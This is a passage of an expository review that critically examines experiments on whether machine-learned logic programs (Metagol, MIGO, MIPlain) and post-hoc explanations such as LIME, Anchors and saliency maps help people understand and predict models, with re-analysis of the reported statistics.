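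The researchers had first tried the materials on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London with a strong background in Prolog. Thirteen of them answered every question correctly. Schmid and colleagues note that this group gained nothing from public names or invented predicates, and suggest that the effects depend on expertise. That is plausible, but the students' scores were so high that they had almost no room to improve.

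### A rule that students couldn't find

All the students in the first experiment already knew what a grandparent was, but the researchers needed a concept that people couldn't recognise to test for ultra-strong learning. They disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry and recruited 43 undergraduates from the same university, who knew Prolog and logic but not ILP.

The students had to imagine working in a laboratory with substances called `aa`, `ab` and so on. They received 21 observations about two reactions, such as `q2(ac,ag)`, which means that reaction `q2` turns `ac` into `ag`. They also received ten test results, which a preprint of the paper lists in full. Five pairs of substances, such as `ac` and `an`, were exothermic, and five were not. The hidden rule was that the second substance must be exactly two reactions away from the first, whichever reactions they were. Metagol's version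 had four rules, one for each possible sequence of two reactions. The first was `exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)`. The others used `q1` then `q2`, `q2` then `q2`, and `q2` then `q1`.

This is the four-rule grandparent program with different names. It contains no invented predicate, so the experiment doesn't test whether predicate invention helps people.

The researchers randomly assigned 22 students to look for the rule themselves. These students studied the observations and test results, tried to describe the concept, and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second, equivalent test. The other 21 students did an unrelated task first, to equalise time and effort, and then saw the rules and took the test once.

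Of the 22 who looked for the rule, 13 wrote down an answer, and only one was right. One student wrote just the last of the four rules, which covers only two of the five positive examples. Another listed some conditions under which a pair is not exothermic and counted every other pair as exothermic, which misclassifies two of the five negative examples. Checking these answers against the ten test results would have exposed both mistakes. An ILP system does this check automatically, but a person needs a good deal of patience to do it.

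The researchers left out the student who had found the rule and got full marks on both tests. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. The students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues conclude that people find some relational concepts hard to learn from examples but easy to understand from an abstract explanation. They base their claim to have demonstrated ultra-strong learning on this result. They add that the result depends on the machine having learned effectively, since a wrong rule couldn't be expected to help.

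### What else could explain the improvement?

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 comes from students who took the test twice. By the second test they had already spent time on the observations and knew what the questions were like, so they might have improved a little even without the rules.

The second group took the test only once, so practice could not have raised its score. Its average of 4.33 was 2.57 points above the first group's unaided score, an explanatory effect of about 0.37. The published means and standard deviations give a t-value of about 3.7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Putting the excluded student back would raise the unaided average only to about 2.0. Practice therefore can't account for most of the improvement.

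The first group scored 0.91 points higher than the second after seeing the rules. This difference was not significant, as the researchers had predicted. But with 21 students in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of more than two points from trying to find the rule first, so the trial doesn't settle whether trying first helps people understand the answer when they see it.

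The unaided score is also below 3.0, the average that pure guessing would have produced, so many students must have chosen "don't know" or followed a wrong rule. If the unaided group had guessed every answer, it would have been only 1.3 points behind the second group. Some students in the second group may also have chosen "don't know", though, and guessing would have raised their scores too. The rules would probably still have helped, but by less than the difference between the published averages.

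A more basic issue is that the rules define "exothermic" completely, so anyone who applies them step by step will get every question right. This is a legitimate test of Michie's criterion, but the students had to discover the concept before the first test and only had to follow instructions in the second. A correct rule written by a teacher would presumably have worked just as well.

It also matters whether the students could still see the rules during the test. In the family experiment, students saw their rules again beside the first question. The researchers don't say what was on the screen in the chemistry experiment, but students could probably still see at least the 21 observations about substances with two-letter names, which would have been hard to memorise. If they could see the rules too, the scores show that they could look up and apply a rule, but not whether they would have remembered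 it later.

Finally, "easy to understand" overstates the results. The second group had studied Prolog and received a complete and correct definition, but got only 62% of the answers right. Students in the family experiment averaged 84% on the grandparent program, which has the same structure. They were different students who had already practised on one program, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests unfamiliar names made the rules considerably harder to use. People who can't read Prolog would probably have done worse with the same notation. The researchers were already running an experiment with such people, using programs translated into ordinary language.

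### A test with the explanation hidden

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, avoided the problems of notation and visibility. They used answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the user describes a problem and a solver finds the solutions, but participants saw the explanations in English. They classified invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti, for example by deciding whether a cactus was slow-growing. For each kind, they studied two positive examples with explanations and then judged six new cases with no explanation in view.

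The full explanation listed every condition that had led to the classification. For example, one cactus was slow-growing because it was "adaptive" (it had many arms and was short), was not leaf-shaped, had few spines, had flowers and had a thick stem. The researchers simplified such explanations in two ways. Removal dropped any condition that made no difference among the cases in the experiment, such as spiky leaves when every flower has them. Clustering merged values that lead to the same result, so that "lives in water" became "lives in water or mud". Participants saw either the full explanation or a version simplified by removal, clustering or both.

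Clustering significantly improved accuracy, and removal significantly reduced the time people took to answer. Clustering resembles predicate invention because both replace several alternatives with a single concept, as "parent" replaces "father" and "mother". But anyone can understand the description "water or mud", unlike an invented predicate labelled only `p1`.

The clustered explanations may also have helped because they contained more information. People who read that a flower needs water because it lives in "water or mud" can use this when a flower in mud comes up in the test, while people who read only that it lives in water can't. This extra fact may have improved accuracy as much as the simpler wording did. Every group received some kind of explanation, so the trial didn't measure how much better any of them is than studying the two examples alone.

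## When does a learned rule fail to help, or do harm?

A learned rule can be correct and clearly worded but still too complex to help people. Ai and colleagues recount that researchers in the early 1980s used decision trees to learn chess endgames, but chess experts struggled to understand the trees because they were so complex. In 1982 Michie described a "human window", a class of programs that people can understand because the programs strike the right balance between how much people must remember and how much they must work out. A later ILP system for chess limited each definition to about seven clauses (single rules or facts), because the psychologist George Miller had estimated that short-term memory holds seven items, give or take two.

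Ai and colleagues tried to make this idea exact. Their cognitive window consists of two conjectures about when an explanation fails to improve on self-learning:

- A rule does harm if it is so long that the number of possible programs of that length exceeds what a given group of people can search.
- A rule brings no benefit if applying it takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem from basic knowledge.

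### How long a rule can people learn?

Ai and colleagues assume that people learn a rule much as Metagol does, by searching through the programs they could build from a few templates and the predicates they know. The size of the search is:

B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

To build one clause, the learner picks one of m templates and fills up to 1 + j slots, each with one of p predicates, where j is the largest number of conditions a clause can have after the "if". That gives m · p^(1+j) possibilities for one clause and (m · p^(1+j))^n for n clauses.

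For noughts and crosses, the researchers set m = 4, j = 2 and p = 2, the two predicates being `move` and `number_of_pairs`. One clause then has 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities, and the total grows quickly:

| Clauses | Possible programs |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| 4 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| 7 | 2³⁵ ≈ 34 billion |

These figures are a rough index, since they leave out the names of the learned predicates and the numbers that `number_of_pairs` needs. With m, p and j fixed, the formula also adds little to a count of clauses, because a program exceeds the bound exactly when it has more clauses than the group can manage. Researchers have to find that limit by testing people.

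It is also debatable whether the size of a search is the right quantity. Someone discovering a rule may need to consider many alternatives, but someone reading an explanation already has the rule. For these readers, the simpler idea behind the formula, that people will remember only part of a long rule, is probably more relevant.

### How much work does a rule save?

To estimate the mental work of applying a rule, Ai and colleagues add up the symbols that a computer would handle while running it. A variable costs 1, a constant costs 1 for each character, and an expression costs 1 for its predicate plus the cost of everything inside the brackets. They give the example of this board, with X to move:

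```
X | X | O
. | X | .
O | . | O
```

In the program, the board is `b(x,x,o,e,x,e,o,e,o)`, where `e` marks an empty square. It costs 10, one for `b` and nine for the squares. X can win by taking the bottom-centre square, which completes the middle column. Finding this move costs 34:

| Step | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Ask for a move from this board to an unknown one | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| Hold the old board and the new one together | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
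| Register that the search has succeeded | 1 |

The researchers compare the effort of applying a rule with the effort of applying a "minimum primitive solution", a program learned from the smallest possible set of background predicates. This program represents what a person could do knowing only the basics. For noughts and crosses, they use the program that MIGO learned.

MIGO learns by playing against a perfect opponent. It starts with little more than the legal moves and the ability to recognise a finished game, and it learns to win in one move, then in two, then in three. Its rule for winning in two, with the invented predicate renamed `safe_move`, is:

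```
win_2(A,B) :- safe_move(A,B), not(safe_move(B,C)).
safe_move(A,B) :- move(A,B), not(win_1(B,C)).
```

In words, X should make a move after which O can't win at once and has no reply that stops X from winning on the next turn. In the position from the beginning of this report, X holds the top-left and bottom-left corners and O holds the top-centre and left-centre squares. To check that the bottom-right corner wins, a player using MIGO's rule has to imagine O's four possible replies and look for a winning answer to each. The mental effort of just holding the four replies in mind is 4 × 21 = 84.

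MIPlain is a variant of MIGO that also learns from moves that fail to win, is biased towards programs that run efficiently, and has `number_of_pairs` as extra background knowledge. Its rule for the same position requires X to have two pairs and O none after the move. Each count has a cognitive cost of 13, for a total of 26, and the player doesn't have to look ahead.

This comparison somewhat favours MIPlain because Ai and colleagues treat `number_of_pairs` as a single step, although a person may have to check all eight lines to count the pairs. Using `number_of_pairs` also makes the rule less general. According to *Can Meta-Interpretive Learning outperform Deep Reinforcement Learning of Evaluable Game strategies?* (2019), the strategies that MIGO learns hold for two-player games in general, while counting pairs only helps in games that players win by completing lines.

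MIPlain has no advantage for wins in one move because both systems learn the same rule, which is to make a move that wins the game. The cognitive window therefore predicts that explaining this rule won't help anyone.

The rule for winning in three does save work, but it is long. MIPlain needs five clauses for it, plus the two for winning in two. Here are the five, with readable names for the four predicates that MIPlain invented:

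```
win_3(A,B) :- move(A,B), threat(B).
threat(A) :- number_of_pairs(A,x,1), reply(A).
reply(A) :- move(A,B), blocked(B).
blocked(A) :- number_of_pairs(A,x,0), finish(A).
finish(A) :- win_2(A,B), win_2_1(B).
```

X makes a move that gives exactly one pair, O blocks it, and X can then win in two. For example, suppose X has taken the top-left corner and O the top-centre square:

```
X | O | .
. | . | .
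. | . | .
```

If X takes the bottom-left corner, O has to block on the left edge, which produces the position discussed above. A player who remembers only the start of the rule, "make one pair", could wrongly choose the bottom-right corner, which also makes one pair. O then blocks by taking the centre, which gives O a pair that X has to block, and with good play the game ends in a draw.

### The Island Game trial

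Ai and colleagues first ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, using undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited through the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk. None showed a consistent effect. The researchers suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. They then switched to the Island Game, the disguised version in which players collect islands and resources instead of making lines.

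Everyone learned the rules of the Island Game and what a pair is. They then chose moves in 15 positions, five for each length of win. In training, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions and learned which was right. One group also saw explanations, which the researchers had translated from MIPlain's rules and illustrated with pictures of the board. For a win in three, the explanation showed the player getting one pair, the opponent blocking it, and the player getting two pairs while the opponent had none. It also showed where the wrong move led and that this move produced too few pairs. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15 positions.

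The main analysis included only the 58 of 90 online participants whose initial scores were within one standard deviation of the mean, 29 in each group. This excluded people who already played well and people who may have been struggling with the website. The results therefore apply to players of middling ability, and complete beginners might respond differently.

| Win in | Clauses | Less work than MIGO's rule? | Effect of the explanation |
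| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One move | 1 | No | No benefit |
| Two moves | 2 | Yes | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | 7 | Yes | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

The cognitive window predicts this pattern. Strikingly, a correct explanation made people play worse. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, to allow for the three comparisons, gives 0.017. The harm for wins in three still meets this threshold, but the benefit for wins in two does not.

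The p-value for wins in three is somewhat ambiguous. The researchers attach it to a drop in the scores of the group given explanations, from before training to after. But they define harm by a different comparison, as doing worse than people who learned by themselves. Their abstract reports that the group given explanations did that too.

The trial also doesn't test mental work alone, because the self-learners had been told what a pair is and so weren't limited to imagining moves and replies, as MIGO's program is. People given the explanations for wins in two still did better than the self-learners, which suggests that they benefited from learning how to use pairs, for example by looking for a move that makes two at once.

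The researchers found no explanatory effect in a second sample, of 13 students from a course at the University of Bamberg, but this result adds almost no evidence. Several other students had dropped out during the experiment. Only nine of the 13 had initial scores in the middle range, and seven of those had seen explanations, which left two people in the comparison group.

### Where did the limit on length come from?

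To apply their first conjecture, Ai and colleagues needed to know how many clauses people can manage. They estimated this from the same trial, in which 30 of the online participants and all 13 students explained six of their moves in writing. For wins in three, few of the online participants' answers covered more than one of the four pair counts in MIPlain's rule, and few of the students' answers covered more than two. The researchers concluded that the limit was two clauses for the online participants and four for the students, so seven clauses was too many for either group.

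The limit came from this trial, so the trial cannot also be used to test whether the limit predicts harm. Any limit from two to six clauses would have fitted the result equally well, because the rule that helped has two clauses and the rule that did harm has seven. To test the limit properly, researchers would need to set it using one group of people and use it to predict which rules harm another group.

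The written answers may also make people's understanding look worse than it was, because the researchers preferred to ask about moves that players had got wrong or hesitated over, which players are least likely to explain well. Still, nobody in any group gave a good explanation of a win in three, including those who had just seen one. This supports the researchers' view that players picked up only part of the rule.

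Wins in three have a longer rule, but they are also harder because the player has to plan further ahead and more squares are empty. To find out whether the rule's length matters, researchers would have to explain the same positions with a long rule and a short one.

The number of clauses is probably a poor measure, by itself, of how hard a rule is to understand. In Muggleton and colleagues' family-tree experiment, students did best on the great-grandparent program, although about half of them saw it written as eight rules. Those rules all follow one pattern, with "father" or "mother" in each place, so a reader can grasp them together. The seven clauses for winning in three each contribute something different. The family-tree students probably also recognised the great-grandparent relation and could rely on what they already knew.

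### Does it help to teach the parts first?

A rule that is too long to learn at once could be taught in pieces. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, a method for putting things in order. Merging combines two sequences that are already in order into one. The person repeatedly compares the first item of each sequence and takes the smaller, until one sequence runs out. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, merge sort first merges neighbouring items into (4, 6), (2, 5) and (1, 3), then merges the first two pairs into (2, 4, 5, 6), and then merges that with (1, 3).

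The participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight. They couldn't see the weights and had to compare two fruits at a time on a balance. The experiment varied two things:

- Some people trained on merging before sorting, and others trained on sorting before merging.
- Some people saw explanations during the merging training, based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned, and others saw only whether their answers were right.

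No participant saw explanations of sorting. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test fell within one standard deviation of the mean. These 79 formed three groups of 20 and one of 19. Each answer's score was its rank correlation with the correct order. For example, 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 earned 0.66 because only one item was out of place. Answers that ran mostly backwards earned half credit.

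People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, and they did not change the effect of learning order.

The researchers explain the effect of the order with a new conjecture about the size of the search. Someone who can already merge needs only three more rules for sorting, each with one main choice among eight predicates, while someone who can't merge needs five rules, each with a choice among six. The first search therefore has 8³ = 512 possibilities and the second has 6⁵ = 7,776 (the researchers compare the logarithms, 3 ln 8 < 5 ln 6). If the conjecture is right, the limit on a rule's length depends on what the learner already knows, and a teacher can make a long rule learnable by teaching part of it first.

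But the people who trained on sorting first may have done worse simply because they had forgotten more by the time of the sorting test. Everyone took that test last. People who had trained on merging first took it soon after their sorting training, while the others completed the merging training and the merging test in between. The researchers acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out when they are studying the order itself.

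They explain the failure of the merging explanations with the cognitive window, which predicts a benefit only when a learned program takes less mental effort to follow than the minimum primitive solution. Metagol's program for merging already uses the smallest set of background predicates that will do the job, so it is itself the minimum primitive solution and the window predicts no benefit. The data are consistent with this prediction but support it only weakly, because a comparison between about 40 people with explanations and 39 without could easily miss a modest benefit. The prediction also depends on which predicates the researchers supplied. With different predicates, the window might have predicted a benefit from the same explanation.

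The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that explanations of one task can improve understanding of the next. This claim rests on a comparison of each person's weighings with those of 24 versions of standard sorting methods. One of these methods, quick sort, picks one item, divides the rest into lighter and heavier, and sorts each part. Among people who had learned merging first and seen explanations, the number who used something like quick sort at least once rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 of 20 in the test (p = 0.031). The group's answers that resembled quick sort also scored higher on average than its other answers (0.83 compared with 0.73).

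Similar increases occurred without explanations. The number of people who used merge sort rose from 2 of 20 to 9 of 20 in the group that learned merging first, and the number who used insertion sort (placing each item into an ordered row) rose from 7 of 19 to 18 of 19 in the group that learned sorting first. A likely reason for all these increases is that the training had four sorting questions and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use any given method. Somebody who uses quick sort on a random fifth of questions has a 59% chance of using it at least once in four questions and an 83% chance in eight. The researchers also chose the most distinctive method in each group after looking at several, which makes small p-values easier to find. The evidence that explanations led people to better methods is therefore weak.

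### Less effort or better understanding?

According to the cognitive window, people should make fewer mistakes with a rule that takes less effort to apply. In their experiment with flowers, mushrooms and cacti, Saribatur and colleagues treated accuracy on new cases as a sign of understanding and the time people took to answer as a sign of effort. Participants couldn't see the explanations during the test, so their answer times reflect the effort of applying what they had learned, not reading the explanations.

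Nineteen people got full explanations, 19 got clustered ones (which merge values that lead to the same result), 15 got explanations with irrelevant conditions removed, and 44 got explanations with both changes. Clustering improved accuracy over the full explanations, both alone (p = 0.009) and combined with removal (p = 0.016). The overall difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.049).

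Removing irrelevant conditions had no significant effect on accuracy or speed by itself, though with 15 people the experiment could have missed one. The evidence that removal saves effort comes from people whose explanations were also clustered. They answered faster than people with full explanations (p = 0.018) and people with clustering alone (p = 0.017). Removal probably caused the second difference, because it was the only thing that distinguished those two groups.

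These results complicate the cognitive window, because removal reduced effort without detectably improving accuracy. Saribatur and colleagues suggest that the full explanations may already have been simple enough for people to use, so that shortening them further could not prevent many mistakes. That would fit the idea of a threshold, but they didn't test longer explanations to find where it lies. They plan to vary the complexity of the full explanations to see when removal starts to affect accuracy.

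Clustering is harder to explain with the window. It can shorten the program, because one rule about "water or mud" replaces two separate rules, but it makes the explanation of a single flower slightly longer. Clustering may help because the explanation covers new cases better, and neither the number of clauses nor the effort of running the program measures that. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* reduces the window to one comparison, in which explanations become counterproductive once they are more complex than the task is demanding. Clustering is also a reason for caution about that simplification.

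Measuring time as well as accuracy could also change how we read the earlier results, because an explanation that has no effect on accuracy may still make a task quicker or less tiring. Ai and colleagues recorded how long players took over each move in the Island Game but defined benefit and harm by accuracy alone. The rule for winning in one move might therefore have saved some players a little effort even though it didn't improve their play. People may not notice when an explanation saves them time or effort. In Saribatur and colleagues' experiment, simpler explanations did not make people significantly more confident or lead them to rate the explanations as more useful.

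## What do post-hoc interpretations show, and do they help people predict a network?

A learned rule specifies exactly what the learner will do, though it may be too long or laborious for people to use. A post-hoc interpretation simplifies the network, so it can be short and clear but still describe the network wrongly. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the network. If fidelity is low, even someone who understands the interpretation perfectly will make wrong predictions.

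### A simple formula for one prediction

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. To explain one prediction, LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. It looks for the formula h that minimises:

Σ π(z) · (M(z) − h(z))² + Ω(h)

- z is an altered copy of the input x, and the sum runs over all the copies.
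- M(z) is the model's output for z, and h(z) is the formula's output.
- π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to x, such as exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
- Ω(h) is a penalty for complexity. In practice it is usually a limit on the number of features.

Take an invented network that scores film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a review that reads "Not bad". LIME can delete either word or both, which gives four versions including the original:

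| Words left | Network's score | Weight | Formula's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The sum of this kind with the smallest weighted error starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 if "not" is present and adds 0.2 if "bad" is present.

The formula therefore gives "bad" a small positive value. In the network, "bad" lowers the score by 0.4 when it stands alone and raises it by 0.5 when it follows "not". A plain sum can't express this, so LIME gives "bad" a single value between the two. A reader who concluded that "bad" raises the network's score would probably be wrong about the next review that contained it. The value also depends on how the four versions are weighted. If they all counted equally, "bad" would get 0.05 and "not" 0.35, and no choice of weights is obviously correct.

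One film review in Hase and Bansal's trial shows how this can go wrong with a real network. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, each with a weight smaller than 0.04, and a constant of 0.91. According to LIME's formula, the review would still be clearly positive with all five words removed. But when the researchers replaced three of them, the network classified the review as negative.

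### A rule that holds nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's second method, Anchors (2018), gives a rule instead of a formula. The rule is a condition A on the input that meets this requirement:

P(M(z) = M(x) | A holds for z) ≥ τ

If A holds, an altered copy gets the same answer as the original with probability at least τ, for example 0.95. For "Not bad", the rule has to require both words. The condition "contains 'not'" isn't enough, because one of the two versions with that word is positive and the other is negative, and the same is true of "contains 'bad'".

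Anchors can express that the two words matter together, which LIME's sum could not, but its rule applies only where the rule's condition holds. For the "bittersweet" review, the method returned that single word as the condition. The edited review had "teary" instead, so the rule gave no prediction. A reader could easily assume that the answer would change without "bittersweet". That would have been correct here, but the rule doesn't support it, because a condition can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary.

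The probability also applies to altered copies, not real reviews. LIME's constant of 0.91 suggests that the network called most copies of this review positive. If so, many other words would probably have passed the same test, and "bittersweet" may have had little effect on the network's answer.

### Maps made from a network's own calculations

LIME and Anchors need only a model's outputs, while other methods use the calculations inside the network. The simplest saliency maps show the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. The gradient can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals a pixel's brightness up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything brighter. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is 0, so the map leaves the pixel blank, even though blacking the pixel out would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

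Integrated gradients, another widely used method, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one. It then multiplies the average by the change in the pixel. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the pixel gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, its full effect. But the result depends on the reference input, so a white image would have given a different map.

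Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from a network's output, dividing each unit's relevance score among the units that fed into it, until the scores reach the pixels. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 3 and received contributions of +3, +1 and −1. The simplest rule divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions, giving scores of 3, 1 and −1. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) used a rule that handles supporting and opposing contributions separately and counts the supporting ones double. This gives 4.5, 1.5 and −3. Both sets of scores add up to 3, but the second makes the opposing unit look three times as important.

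The choice of method therefore affects the map even when the network stays the same. People also have to work out what a highlighted area means. In one of Alqaraawi and colleagues' examples, the network recognised a train and the map highlighted the lines beneath it. In another, the network identified a train where there was none, and the map highlighted edges that looked like rails. The two maps suggest that the network recognises trains by their rails, but they aren't enough to establish it.

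### A path to a different answer

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Hase and Bansal adapted a method of this kind from image generators to text and tables:

1. Make many altered versions of the input and keep those for which the model gives a different answer.
2. Choose the version with the fewest edits. If there is a tie, choose the one that the network represents most similarly to the original.
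3. Apply the edits one at a time, always picking the one that changes the model's scores least, and show the scores after each step.

For the "bittersweet" review, the path ended at "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the network classified as negative. Every step was a true statement about the network, so the path was perfectly faithful in the narrow sense. But many other paths also cross the boundary between positive and negative, and this one gave readers little help with the version they had to judge, which had different words in the same places. The edits can also produce text that no one would write ("simple in link"), and how a network behaves on such text may reveal little about how it behaves on real reviews.

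### From a map to a claim about behaviour

Researchers often use saliency maps to support claims about what a game-playing agent has learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. All of them treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some would have been very hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

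The researchers then tested three claims of this kind themselves by changing the state of the game. One was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Players can score well by making a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them, and a well-known interpretation is that trained agents learn to aim for the tunnel. A saliency map did highlight the tunnel strongly. But when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the strength of the highlighting varied with the tunnel's position, and the highlighting didn't carry over to a mirror image of the screen. Because the map depended on the tunnel's location, it was poor evidence that the agent generally aims for tunnels. The agent may still have done so, since the researchers measured the highlighting and not where the ball went.

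In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few moments, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, by an amount that depended on the change, but the highlighting of the score hardly changed. The maps correctly marked the score as important but did not show how the agent used it.

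The third claim was that the maps highlight enemies more strongly as they approach, which had seemed clear from watching the game. When the researchers measured the distances over 1,000 frames, they found no substantial relationship between distance and highlighting. Moving the enemies closer made almost no difference either. People had seen a pattern that wasn't there, so the mistake had nothing to do with the map's fidelity.

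### Testing an explanation against the network

Researchers can test fidelity without human participants. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses two common tests. Comprehensiveness measures whether the model's answer changes when the most important words are removed. Sufficiency measures whether the answer stays the same when only those words are left.

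In the "Not bad" example, LIME's most important word is "not". Removing it leaves "bad" and changes the network's prediction from positive to negative, so the explanation passes the first test. Keeping only "not" gives a score of 0.4, which is negative, so the explanation fails the second. An explanation can look faithful or unfaithful depending on which test a researcher reports. Both tests also use incomplete sentences, which may never have appeared in the network's training data.

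A more basic check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. An explanation of a random network may look convincing because it highlights what a person would consider important, such as the outline of an animal. In such cases, people cannot tell whether an explanation describes the network by judging how reasonable it seems.

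### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal's trial was the first to isolate how such explanations affect people's ability to predict a model. They collected 2,166 predictions about two networks from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network classified short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used records of people's age, work and other details to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each network was right a little over 80% of the time.

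The researchers compared LIME, Anchors, counterfactual paths, prototypes, and a combination of all four. A prototype model turns each input into a list of numbers, compares it with stored examples called prototypes, and assigns the input the class of the nearest one. The explanation shows that prototype and the words or columns that most affected the match.

This method is not purely post-hoc, because the network uses the comparison with prototypes to reach its answer. It also used a separately trained network, which was slightly less accurate than the networks the other methods explained. A difference between prototypes and LIME could therefore be due to the network as well as the explanation.

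The table shows the change in the percentage of correct predictions after students saw explanations. The first two columns divide the responses by data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
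| Prototypes | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Counterfactual paths | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| All four combined | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67 | 70.74 | 69.71 | 63.13 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's gain on income records (p = 0.014) and the gain from prototypes on counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the table contains 20 comparisons, and one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance if no method had any effect.

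However, the trial could easily have missed real benefits. For film reviews, each method's 95% confidence interval includes a gain of ten points.

LIME may have worked better on income records because every record has the same columns. Someone who learns that education carries a large weight for one person can use this for the next person, while a word that mattered in one review may not appear in another. Prototypes helped only when students could see the explanation beside the case they were judging. In the forward test they could not see it, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

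The combination of all four methods did no better than the individual methods. It gave students the most information, but also the most to take in, much like the long rule for winning in three moves.

Students rated LIME highest for both kinds of data. For income records, they rated the combination second highest and prototypes lowest. For film reviews, a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with an estimated change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, a range that includes no change.

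### Cats, horses and saliency maps

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested saliency maps on 64 people with a technical background. They had to predict whether an image-recognition network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could look at 12 similar ones along with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw maps for these 12 examples, made by relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about. Half of those who saw maps, and half of those who didn't, also saw the network's numerical scores.

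People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). This is a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. The numerical scores had no significant effect.

Both groups scored lower than somebody who always answered "yes", who would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. People could have noticed this tendency in the examples, where the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12. But they seem to have judged for themselves whether the animal was there and then assumed that the network would agree. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of these deliberately difficult photographs.

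Across all participants, accuracy averaged 79.4% when the network was right, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one that was. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%. The two sets of figures are consistent if the higher ones refer only to people who saw maps. In that case, almost all of the maps' benefit came from photographs that the network got wrong, and the largest gain, from about 30% to 44%, was for animals it missed. This would be useful if confirmed, because users most need to anticipate errors. But the researchers caution that they did not design the trial to compare kinds of answer.

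The maps changed which features participants believed the network relied on. Of the features listed by participants with maps, 83.9% were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and participants mentioned the background and colours more often.

This wasn't necessarily an improvement. Contrast and lighting can affect a network's answer, but they are properties of the whole image, so a map can't mark them in one place. A map also can't mark something that is missing. When the network failed to detect an animal, the map was often nearly blank. Highlighting an ear also doesn't show how far the score would fall if the ear were hidden.

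### Editing a review to change the answer

People may not be able to predict a network's answer after seeing only a few examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) added a task that needs only partial knowledge of the model. The 173 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, read hotel reviews and guessed whether a model would call each one genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its answer, without altering what the review said about the stay. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We".

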